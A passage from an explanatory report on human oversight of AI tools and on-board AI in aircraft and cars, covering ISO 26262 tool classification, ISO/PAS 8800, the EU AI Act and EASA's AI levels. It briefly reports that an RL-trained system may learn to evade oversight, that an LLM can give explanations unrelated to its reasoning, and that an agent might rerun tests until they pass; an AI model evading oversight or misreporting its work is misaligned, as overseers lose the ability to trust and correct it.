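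NVIDIA anticipated part of this objection, and its slides list automation bias, overconfidence and complacency caused by missed defects among the risks of an AI reviewer. Besides the ban on editing and the rule about sole evidence, the main safeguard is to tune the tool to miss as little as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that an extra review wastes little effort if it repeats an earlier one, and is useful if nobody has reviewed the item yet. To limit false alarms, they propose combining the votes of several models, choosing the models carefully and refining the prompts. They also test the tool against a reference set of examples. Their measures go beyond similarity of wording because ordinary text metrics misjudge small differences that matter for safety, such as the one between "shall not exceed" and "shall exceed".

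Fewer misses reduce the dependence on human attention. In the example above, a tool that flagged 45 of the 50 defects could leave at most 5 unfound, however carelessly people read the rest. But false alarms take time to check and can also make engineers less careful. If the tool raises 450 flags to find those 45 defects, nine flags in ten are wrong, and an engineer who has dismissed thirty in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

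The rule about sole evidence formally requires a human review, but TD1 depends on that review being as thorough as it was before the team adopted the tool, which the rule does not show. A team could support the rating by having engineers finish their own review before they see the tool's findings, or by measuring how many defects engineers still find in requirements that the tool passed. Without support of this kind, TD2 seems the safer rating for missed defects, because the standard advises caution when in doubt. The tool would then be at TCL2, and NVIDIA would have to qualify it.

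### Where "AI-TU1" comes from, and the status of ISO/IEC TS 22440

NVIDIA's classification also includes "AI-TU1", where AI-TU stands for AI tool usage. It denotes a lower risk because the AI affects safety only indirectly and cannot change the requirements on its own. ISO 26262 has no such category, and Di Miscio and Saracino do not name a source for it.

The origin may be ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing. In its June 2026 workshop slides, ELISA highlights an appendix of the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The connection is a guess based on the matching subject and timing.

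The specification is to have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements. The German standards body DIN lists its scope as including the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which would cover an LLM agent that drafts code or reviews requirements. ISO/IEC proposed Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, and ELISA still described the work as a draft in June. Carmakers can use the drafts to anticipate the rules, but it would be premature to base a safety case on them.

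ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that preceded TS 22440, is available now. The identical Indian edition, BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), sorts AI by how a project uses it. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside the safety-related system. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that may affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that cannot affect it.

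B1 applies if automated decision-making is possible in the function under development, and B2 applies if it is not. On the most natural reading, an agent that writes the torque limiter's code is at B1, because the limiter acts without the driver's approval. The choice between B1 and B2 does not depend on whether a person approves the agent's work. AI-TU1 apparently does depend on something like that approval, so it is not equivalent to B2.

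The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III than to Class I. If an LLM is in Class III, the report offers no accepted way to rely on it, even as a development tool. Clause 11 of ISO 26262 is more permissive in practice because a team that detects the model's errors in the output does not have to prove that the model is reliable.

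### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has the most promising title of the automotive documents. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, often as a forerunner to one. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to vehicles that contain AI, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. It covers the safety requirements for the AI, the training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring in service.

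ISO (2024) gives little guidance on LLM agents that engineers use as tools. According to its published scope, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The August 2024 draft draws the same boundary in the terms of TR 5469. Its guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C, which leaves out both levels for AI used during development.

Clause 15 covers confidence in the frameworks and software tools that engineers use to develop an AI model, such as the library that trains a pedestrian detector. These tools need not use AI themselves. The clause might apply to an LLM agent that helped develop the detector, but it was not written for an agent that edits conventional brake software.

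ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. It registered Part 1, on definitions and concepts, as a new project in October 2026. ISO limits the series to AI technology installed in production vehicles, so AI development tools will probably fall under ISO 26262 and TS 22440 instead.

### Where practitioners want a person

ISO/PAS 8800 has nevertheless prompted a study of where AI could help engineers with safety work. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis written at Chalmers University of Technology in partnership with IBM, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers about the difficulties of conforming to the specification. They then rated five of its clauses for human oversight, how much AI could help with the work, and how much of the work a company could hand over to AI.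 They revised these ratings after interviews with six other practitioners, most of them specialists in functional or system safety.

| Work under ISO/PAS 8800 | Human oversight | Help from AI | Scope for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management and planning (clause 7) | Person in the loop | High | Medium |
| Safety argument (clause 8) | Person in the loop | High | Medium |
| Deriving safety requirements (clause 9) | Person in the loop | Medium | Low |
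| Data (clause 11) | Person in the loop, in places on the loop | High | High |
| Verification and validation (clause 12) | Person in the loop | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

A person in the loop takes part in the work, while a person on the loop monitors it and intervenes if necessary. The participants kept a person in the loop for all five clauses, even where much of the work could be automated. Their main reason was that an AI cannot be legally responsible for a decision. They also thought current AI was too immature to trust, although they accepted that people make mistakes too.

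The low rating for deriving requirements is the most relevant to LLM agents. Turning a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable criteria requires judgement about what the goal means, and an error there affects all later work. This supports NVIDIA's decision to let AI review requirements before letting it write them.

The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements of AI performance. Six people reviewed them, and the participants generally knew of the specification but had not applied it. The study concerned the development of vehicles that contain AI. The balance may differ for conventional software, particularly for data work, which has no close counterpart there.

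Every claim of TD1 assumes that the planned reviews take place, and the interviews give some reason to doubt that they always do. One of the twelve participants in the first round said that having someone else review a change takes longer and that people often see it as extra documentation. Another said that doing hazard analysis after the programming was a fairly common problem, and a third said companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 when they do not. The thesis does not measure how common such shortcuts are. A tool classification written at the start of a project records the reviews that the team intends to do, so an assessor who wants to know whether TD1 was justified should ask for the review records, including the defects that people found in work the agent had passed or produced.

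## What does the EU AI Act require, and does it reach this work?

Unlike DO-178C and ISO 26262, which are industry documents, the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is law. It has an article headed "Human oversight", but that article most likely does not determine what a person must check when an agent only drafts and checks work products. The Act's oversight duties cover high-risk AI systems, a legal category that rarely includes engineering tools, and the Act leaves aircraft and vehicles mostly to their own sector laws.

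The duties still matter because the European Commission must take some of them into account when it writes rules for AI in aircraft and vehicles. They also describe fairly well what an engineer needs from an agent, whatever the law requires.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A carmaker that buys an agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent for its own engineers is both a provider and a deployer.

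Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026), the provider must design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context (paragraph 3). The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

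The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples below show what each ability would mean for the agent that revises the invented torque limiter, if Article 14 applied to it:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The engineer would need to know, for instance, that the agent often overlooks timing constraints that no requirement states.
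- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.
- Interpret the output correctly. A test report that shows a pass should also show that the agent ran the test five times to get it.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The engineer could restore the old requirement only if the database had kept it.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. If the engineer stops the agent after it has changed the requirement to 50 milliseconds but before it has changed the code, the two disagree. A safe stop would have to undo the first change or keep it away from other teams.

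The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. No other part of the article sets a number of reviewers.

Most of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, whereas the certification standards require that they have done so. A provider could meet Article 14 with an agent that runs for an hour without asking for approval, if an engineer can follow its work, stop it and undo the result, and if this is enough oversight for the risk. But its code would fail a DO-178C audit unless someone had reviewed it and recorded the review. Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the person who wrote the prompt, and it doesn't mention reviewing a plan before the system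 acts.

The wording on automation bias is fairly weak too. The provider must enable people to remain aware of this bias, but an engineer can know about it and still accept a wrong answer, so testing is needed to find out whether oversight works in practice.

### What Article 26 adds for the company that uses the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who can see that an agent is going wrong, but needs a manager's permission to stop it, arguably lacks the necessary authority. The deployer may otherwise organise the work as it likes.

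It must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work.

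Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. An aircraft programme can take years, so an applicant that wants to use the record of an agent's run as certification evidence would have to keep it far longer. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may control some of the logs, so the applicant would need a contract that gives it access to them.

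### Is the agent a high-risk system?

An LLM agent is an AI system under the Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act doesn't define "agent", but that agents meet every element of its definition of an AI system. The Act has separate rules for the underlying model, which bind the company that supplies it.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Drafting engineering documents is not on the list, but monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is. If a company used an agent to score how carefully each engineer reviews, and judged engineers by those scores, that use could be high-risk.

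The second way is through Article 6(1). It covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of the key term, "safety component", in July 2026.

Under the new definition, a safety component is a component of a product or of an AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The torque limiter is a component of the car and meets both conditions, but it is conventional C code, not an AI system. The agent that wrote the code is an AI system, but it is used only in the design office and is not a component of the car. On this reading, neither is a high-risk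 AI system.

However, the Omnibus also added paragraph 1b to Article 6, under which AI systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" qualify as safety components. The paragraph does not repeat the requirement that the system be part of a product. Someone could therefore argue that it covers an agent that writes a torque limiter, since a faulty limiter could endanger people.

This argument is probably wrong. Paragraph 1b is an exception to paragraph 1a, which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, automation and quality control. Nothing suggests that paragraph 1b was meant to extend the category to tools outside the product. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that they changed the definition because the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. An agent's mistake must also get past reviews and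 tests before it can hurt anyone.

The exclusion in paragraph 1a may not cover an agent that reviews ASIL D requirements, because the agent assists its users with a safety-related aspect of their work. The better argument is that the agent is not a component of the vehicle.

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A team should check whether the examples cover engineering tools and when the guidelines were published, since guidance from before July 2026 may use the old definition.

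### Why most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and vehicles

Even if the argument above is wrong and an authority treats the torque limiter's agent as a safety component of the car, Article 14 would not apply to it directly because of how the Act treats vehicles.

Annex I has two sections. Products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as those in their own legislation. Section B covers products with established approval systems. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, Section B includes the two main vehicle laws. Regulation 2018/858 is the framework for approving vehicle types, and Regulation 2019/2144 sets type-approval requirements for vehicle safety.

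Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to a high-risk system related to a Section B product, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Those that apply are Article 6(1), which classifies the system as high-risk; Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

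The civil aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, is also in Section B, but its entry is narrower than the vehicle entries, covering only the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their parts. Crewed airliners therefore seem to be outside Annex I, so AI in their flight controls would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). The Act reaches airliners through Article 108 instead.

Article 108 amends the aviation law. When the Commission adopts certain detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Article 14. The amendment covers airworthiness rules for crewed aircraft as well as drones. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's copy of the final provisions, also contains equivalent amendments to the vehicle approval framework (Article 107) and to the rules on automated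 vehicles in Regulation 2019/2144 (Article 109).

Articles 107 to 109 bind the Commission when it writes rules, so an applicant has no new duty until those rules exist. The Commission must "take into account" the Act's requirements, which leaves it more freedom than an instruction to copy them would. The articles do not carry over the deployer's duties in Article 26, because those are in Section 3 of the chapter. Because the articles concern AI that is a safety component, the resulting rules will mainly cover AI on board. For aviation, EASA has already proposed specifications in response to the Act.

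### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I. Many papers still give the Act's general date of August 2026, but the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the duties. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. One of the late standards is prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which should eventually give providers a more detailed way to meet Article 14.

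Articles 102 to 110 were not postponed and have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already take Article 14 into account when it adopts the relevant aviation and vehicle rules. The Omnibus also extended this duty to more parts of the aviation law, including the rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

The Omnibus changed Annex I only by moving machinery from Section A to Section B, leaving the aircraft and vehicle entries as they were. For an aerospace or automotive company, this matters mostly in the factory, for example if a production robot uses AI to detect people nearby. The Commission must add the corresponding requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for aircraft or vehicles.

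| Use of AI | Position under the Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LLM agent that drafts conventional brake software | Most likely not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| AI safety component in a car | High-risk, but Article 14 takes effect only through vehicle rules | No deadline for those rules |
| AI safety component in a drone | High-risk, but Article 14 takes effect only through aviation rules | No deadline for those rules |
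| AI safety component in a crewed airliner | Apparently outside Annex I, but Article 108 covers the aviation rules | No deadline for those rules |
| AI safety component in a factory robot | Requirements come through the machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that evaluates engineers' performance | High-risk under Annex III, so Articles 14 and 26 apply directly | 2 December 2027 |

### What applies to a drafting agent now

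A company whose agent is not high-risk still has some duties under the Act. Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, requires all providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's knowledge and the context of use. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For an engineering team, a short course on how the agent tends to fail would be a sensible measure, but it would not replace the reviews that DO-178C and ISO 26262 require.

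Nannini and colleagues classify common kinds of agent by the laws they trigger. For coding agents, they list Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. They list no high-risk trigger, which supports the conclusion above, but they considered coding agents in general, not specifically those that write safety-critical code. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts certified aviation products and vehicles covered by Regulation 2019/2144, so it will matter mainly for other software the company sells.

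The United States and the United Kingdom have no general AI statute like the EU's, and neither appears to have a law that specifically requires a person to oversee an AI tool that drafts certification evidence. In American aviation, the duty to check this evidence comes from the FAA rules and guidance described earlier. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so no authority approves the evidence before sale, and the manufacturer is responsible if an agent's mistake leads to a recall. British aviation rules descend from the EU's and include a similar independent check of compliance documents. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles, not the tools used to design them.

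The EU AI Act can apply to a provider or deployer outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so it might cover an American applicant that sends agent-drafted documents to EASA.

### Which actions need a person's approval?

The Act does not list any actions that an agent may take only with a person's approval. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of technologies for which assessment bodies can seek designation, and without defining it.

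Nannini and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete a long task alone. They argue that an agent's legal position depends less on its internal design than on where it operates, what it does to outside systems, and whose rights its actions affect. A provider should therefore begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also want limits on the agent's privileges to be enforced outside the language model. A database that blocks edits to approved requirements will stop the agent even if the model fails to follow a prompt instruction not to make them.

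The same inventory can help a team decide where to require approval. The torque limiter's agent reads requirements, compiles code in its own workspace, runs simulator tests and writes to the shared requirements database. The first three actions change nothing that other people rely on, so they could reasonably go ahead without approval, with the test runs logged. Writing to the database can mislead another team within minutes, so a person should approve it first. This division is an engineering judgement, which the Act does not require.

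Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts during use and nobody can trace the drift. They also warn that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may learn to evade oversight.

*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 15 professionals about LLM agents that would check a project's requirements against the AI Act. Eight (53%) preferred a co-pilot with mandatory human approval, and three (20%) preferred an agent that only makes suggestions.

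Eleven respondents planned to adopt AI support for requirements work within 6 to 12 months. Twelve would let an agent draft and structure requirements, and ten would let it write test cases and acceptance criteria. In return they wanted safeguards, and the most popular technical one, chosen by eleven, was limiting the agent's access to what its task needs. Most would tolerate error rates of up to 10%. At that rate, up to 20 of 200 drafted requirements would be wrong, which is acceptable for safety-critical work only if the approver finds nearly all of them.

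The result is weak evidence of what aerospace or automotive engineers think. Lai and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and call the findings exploratory. Only two of the 15 respondents worked in industry and manufacturing, while most of the others came from research, consulting or IT. The tool was meant to check compliance with the AI Act, which is a different task from writing brake software. The survey measured preferences, so it cannot show whether mandatory approval catches errors.

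## What changes when the AI is part of the aircraft or vehicle?

When an AI system helps fly an aircraft or drive a car, the person overseeing it is a pilot, an air traffic controller or a driver, who may have only seconds to act. They cannot send a bad output back for correction, because the aircraft or car has already moved. The applicant therefore has to build oversight into the product and show that an ordinary crew or driver can carry it out.

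### Why review before release is not enough

Engineers still review an on-board AI system before release, but they learn less from the review than they would with conventional software. They can compare a torque limiter's code with its requirement line by line. A trained model has no code they can check this way, so they test it on examples and infer how it will behave on other inputs.

In Issue 2 of its AI concept paper (March 2024), EASA expects that a model in service will sometimes receive inputs outside the conditions it was designed for, because a sensor fails or operating conditions change. For example, a runway-recognition model trained mostly on dry runways may first encounter heavy snow two years after approval, when only the crew can notice that something is wrong.

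Supervision during operation cannot replace the earlier review either. An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers about 72 metres a second. If the pilot takes two seconds to notice a wrong steering command, three to understand it and two to correct it, the aircraft flies half a kilometre in those seven seconds. A warning that comes five seconds before the aircraft leaves the safe path is too late for this pilot, even if they are fully attentive.

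In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

In its existing guidance on flight-deck design, EASA accepts that nobody can predict the probability of a crew error. An applicant would therefore have little basis for claiming that pilots will catch 99% of the AI's mistakes, and has to argue instead from the design of the displays, controls, procedures and training.

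### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies on-board AI by who holds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Issue 2 has three levels, each with two sub-levels. By September 2026, EASA had also listed a Level 0 for AI that has no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision.

| Level | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software that sorts sensor data in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
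| 1A, augmentation | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Interprets the information, decides and acts |
| 1B, assistance | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Chooses among the options |
| 2A, cooperation | An assistant that sets up the aircraft for landing | Directs the AI, and can check every decision and stop every action |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot aircraft | Shares authority, monitors the AI and can step into every action |
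| 3A, safeguarded automation | A fleet of drones watched by one operator on the ground | Steps in when alerted, to keep the operation safe |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | A fully autonomous flight | Has no role during the operation |

FOR-DEC AI, the cockpit system that AVweb described among the contest finalists, would probably be Level 1B because it helps a crew compare options. Boeing also studied an automatic taxiing system with EASA. The crew monitors that system and can override or disconnect it at any time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper*.

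The applicant classifies a system once, by the highest level it can reach, and chooses the higher level when in doubt. A virtual co-pilot that usually makes suggestions but can change the flight plan by itself gets the level for changing the flight plan. This stops an applicant from getting lighter treatment by pointing to how most crews will use the system.

The step from Level 2B to 3A changes the overseer's job most. At Level 2, the person follows the operation and can intervene in anything. At Level 3A, the person waits for an alert, so a missing or late alert leaves the system without oversight. Workload can also delay the operator's response. Suppose one operator watches ten drones, each of which raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. The operator is then busy a quarter of the time, and about one alert in four arrives while they are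 still dealing with another. The overlap would be far worse if a storm affected all ten drones at once.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-making authority. Taken literally, this would rule out EASA's Levels 2B and 3. It would probably also rule out some Level 2A systems, because EASA allows those to decide automatically as long as the pilot can overrule them.

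### What the system must give its overseer

The objectives in Issue 2 are not binding rules, although EASA can bring them into an individual certification project. They tell an applicant what EASA expects a pilot or controller to have. The main ones for oversight are these:

- Monitoring (EXP-04 to EXP-07): the system must indicate how confident it is in its output. It must also check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, known as the operational design domain, and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits.
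- Alerting (EXP-19): the user must learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them.
- Explanation (EXP-10 to EXP-17): the applicant must decide which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. The explanation must be clear and valid, and it must help the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. The user must be able to ask for more detail.
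- Training (EXP-18): users must have procedures for what to do when the monitoring reports a problem.
- Recording (EXP-08 and EXP-09): the system's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the user must be available afterwards, for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

The requirement for human override follows from EASA's AI levels. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for Level 2, so a system that doesn't let a human do this cannot be at Level 2.

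Timing is the hardest part of the explanation objectives. In EASA's example, an AI system that can lower the undercarriage has to tell the crew before it does so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. But EASA accepts that an explanation may be useless in a time-critical situation, when nobody has time to read it. The pilot then relies on what EASA calls latent explainability, meaning knowledge of the system gained in training. If the training did not cover the situation, the pilot has to accept or reject the output without knowing how the system reached it.

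EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with less trust may want more. Where the design allows it, users can set the level of detail themselves. A weakness of this guidance is that a pilot who trusts the system too much may choose the setting that shows the least evidence that the system is wrong. An applicant could reduce this risk by setting a minimum level of detail, such as always displaying the weather report behind a suggested diversion.

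The difficulty of monitoring also depends on the type of input. For a few sensor readings, engineers can set an allowed range and trigger an alarm when a reading falls outside it. EASA warns that this becomes much harder for images and natural language. A photograph can have normal brightness and sharpness and still show a runway unlike any in the training data. The monitor then needs a separate method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which will sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

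Because of these limits, EASA does not rely on the overseer alone. It initially accepts AI components trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) only at DAL C or below, and those trained without labels (unsupervised learning) only at DAL D. The applicant also may not lower the assurance level of items inside the AI component. For now, this cap on assurance level probably improves safety as much as the displays do, because it keeps AI out of the functions where a missed mistake would be worst.

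### What aviation rules do not yet cover

Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2 only. It applies only to models that learn before approval and then stay fixed, and it excludes reinforcement learning. EASA planned to cover LLMs in a later issue.

The formal rulemaking also starts from Issue 2. Under EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, a general framework comes first, followed by guidance on compliance and then by changes to the rules of each aviation domain. The list of affected rules has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

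EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for comment for three months. It contains the general framework, which responds to the EU AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 with supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves generative AI for later.

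EASA plans to publish a second proposal in 2026 that applies the framework to the individual domains. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal. An applicant with an AI system for the cockpit therefore has a fairly clear idea of what EASA wants, but no final rule to comply with.

The concept paper is being updated faster than the rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason over an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3, at which the human may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement does not mention LLMs.

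*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of EASA's proposal, gives more detail but is much less authoritative than EASA's own text. According to the essay, the proposal brings LLMs into scope and cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. So EASA seems ready to consider an LLM on board, at least for functions where its failure would do little harm.

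The essay also describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the operation in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14, but the case for delegated oversight is weak because that article is about oversight by people. The case would be stronger if people set the limits that the independent system enforces and could stop the operation when that system reports a problem.

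None of this means that pilotless airliners are close. In October 2024, EASA was aiming for Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. That forecast is two years old, and EASA's timetable for guidance is now well ahead of it, but having guidance for a level of AI is still well short of approving an aircraft that uses it.

The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, due at the end of 2026, is meant to supply much of the missing engineering detail. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, and its American counterpart SAE are writing it together for airborne and ground systems. This process standard sets out how to specify, train, test and integrate a model and what evidence to keep. The working group has aimed the first edition at models trained by supervised learning before approval, so it will help a team building a runway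 detector much more than a team building an LLM agent that chooses its own steps.

### Cars: who is watching the road?

Road rules depend on whether the driver has to watch the road. In driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver supervises it constantly and is responsible for the driving. In automated driving, the system drives under defined conditions and has to be safe without constant supervision. Carmakers use SAE's levels 0 to 5, which do not match EASA's. SAE Level 2 is driver assistance. At SAE Level 3, the car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, and from Level 4 it does not depend on the driver.

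UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with driver assistance to monitor whether the driver is still engaged. If the driver looks away or stops responding, the car must escalate its warnings and eventually stop itself. The regulation treats keeping the driver attentive as the carmaker's job. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Tempe crash similarly had to stay attentive in a test car.

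UN Regulation No. 157 lets drivers stop watching the road while an automated lane-keeping system drives on motorways, at up to 130 km/h since an amendment took effect in 2023. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts an emergency stop. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, and the system must handle whatever happens over that distance without the driver's help.

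The UN is preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle regulations forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. Regulation No. 157 took about half a year from adoption to entry into force, so on the same timetable the new regulation would apply from early 2027 at the earliest. A manufacturer should confirm its current status before planning an approval around it.

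These regulations are about the finished vehicle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, gives engineers guidance on a hazard that ISO 26262 mostly leaves out, which arises when a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still misclassify a white lorry as bright sky. ISO 21448 calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

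Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate, then look for unknown hazards through simulation and long test drives. Reviewers can't check a scenario that nobody has found, which is another reason why review has to continue as monitoring after release.

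ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If a car steers well for an hour, some drivers will pick up their phones. The carmaker has to consider what behavior the design encourages and reduce the risk, for example with driver monitoring, rather than just tell drivers in the manual to stay alert.

### What would an LLM agent on board have to do?

No final rule sets requirements for an LLM agent on board an aircraft or car, so the following is inferred from rules and guidance written for other kinds of AI. A hypothetical example is an agent that helps an airline crew when a passenger falls seriously ill. It reads weather reports, runway notices and messages from the airline, then suggests an airport and prepares the route.

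If the pilots choose the airport and enter the route themselves, the agent is at Level 1B. If they choose the airport and the agent loads the route, it is at Level 2A. If it can choose and load a new route on its own while sharing the task with the crew, it is at Level 2B. Its makers would be wise to plan for DAL D, since EASA limits unsupervised learning to that level and developers train LLMs largely on unlabelled text. They would also need a fixed copy of the model, as with a qualified tool.

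The next problem is that engineers can define an input range for fuel or wind speed, but not for the sentences an airline might send. They could narrow the task by giving the agent only standard messages and letting it choose only from airports that conventional software has checked for runway length and fuel. The worst remaining mistake would then be a poor choice among those airports, and the crew would have a fair chance of noticing it.

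Explaining an answer is harder for an LLM than for most AI, because an LLM can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Such an explanation might be clear and relevant but still fail EASA's objective on validity. The display should therefore show facts the pilots can check, such as the latest weather report, the fuel remaining on arrival and the distance to a hospital. Showing a fluent paragraph instead would make a wrong suggestion easier to accept.

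An agent can also take several actions in the time a pilot needs to read about one. Level 2 requires the pilot to be able to intervene in every action, so the agent would have to pause before each step that affects the flight. For instance, it could load the route as a draft and wait for a pilot to activate it. The recorder would need to keep the messages the agent read, the results its tools returned, and what the crew saw and did.

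In a car, the oversight needed would depend on whether the agent controls the vehicle's motion. An assistant that changes the destination in the navigation system leaves the driving to the driver. If the agent decides when to change lanes and the driver must supervise, Regulation No. 171 requires the carmaker to keep the driver engaged. If the driver may look away, the car has to stay safe even when the agent is wrong or slow to answer. With today's LLMs, that probably means leaving steering and braking to a separate system that can reject the agent's requests.

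## What should a person check in an agent's plan?

When an agent works on the ground, an engineer can read its plan and correct it before the agent changes anything. A plan is much shorter than the work it describes, so a mistake takes little effort to fix at this stage. But the review is useful only if the plan contains what the reviewer needs to know and the agent follows it.

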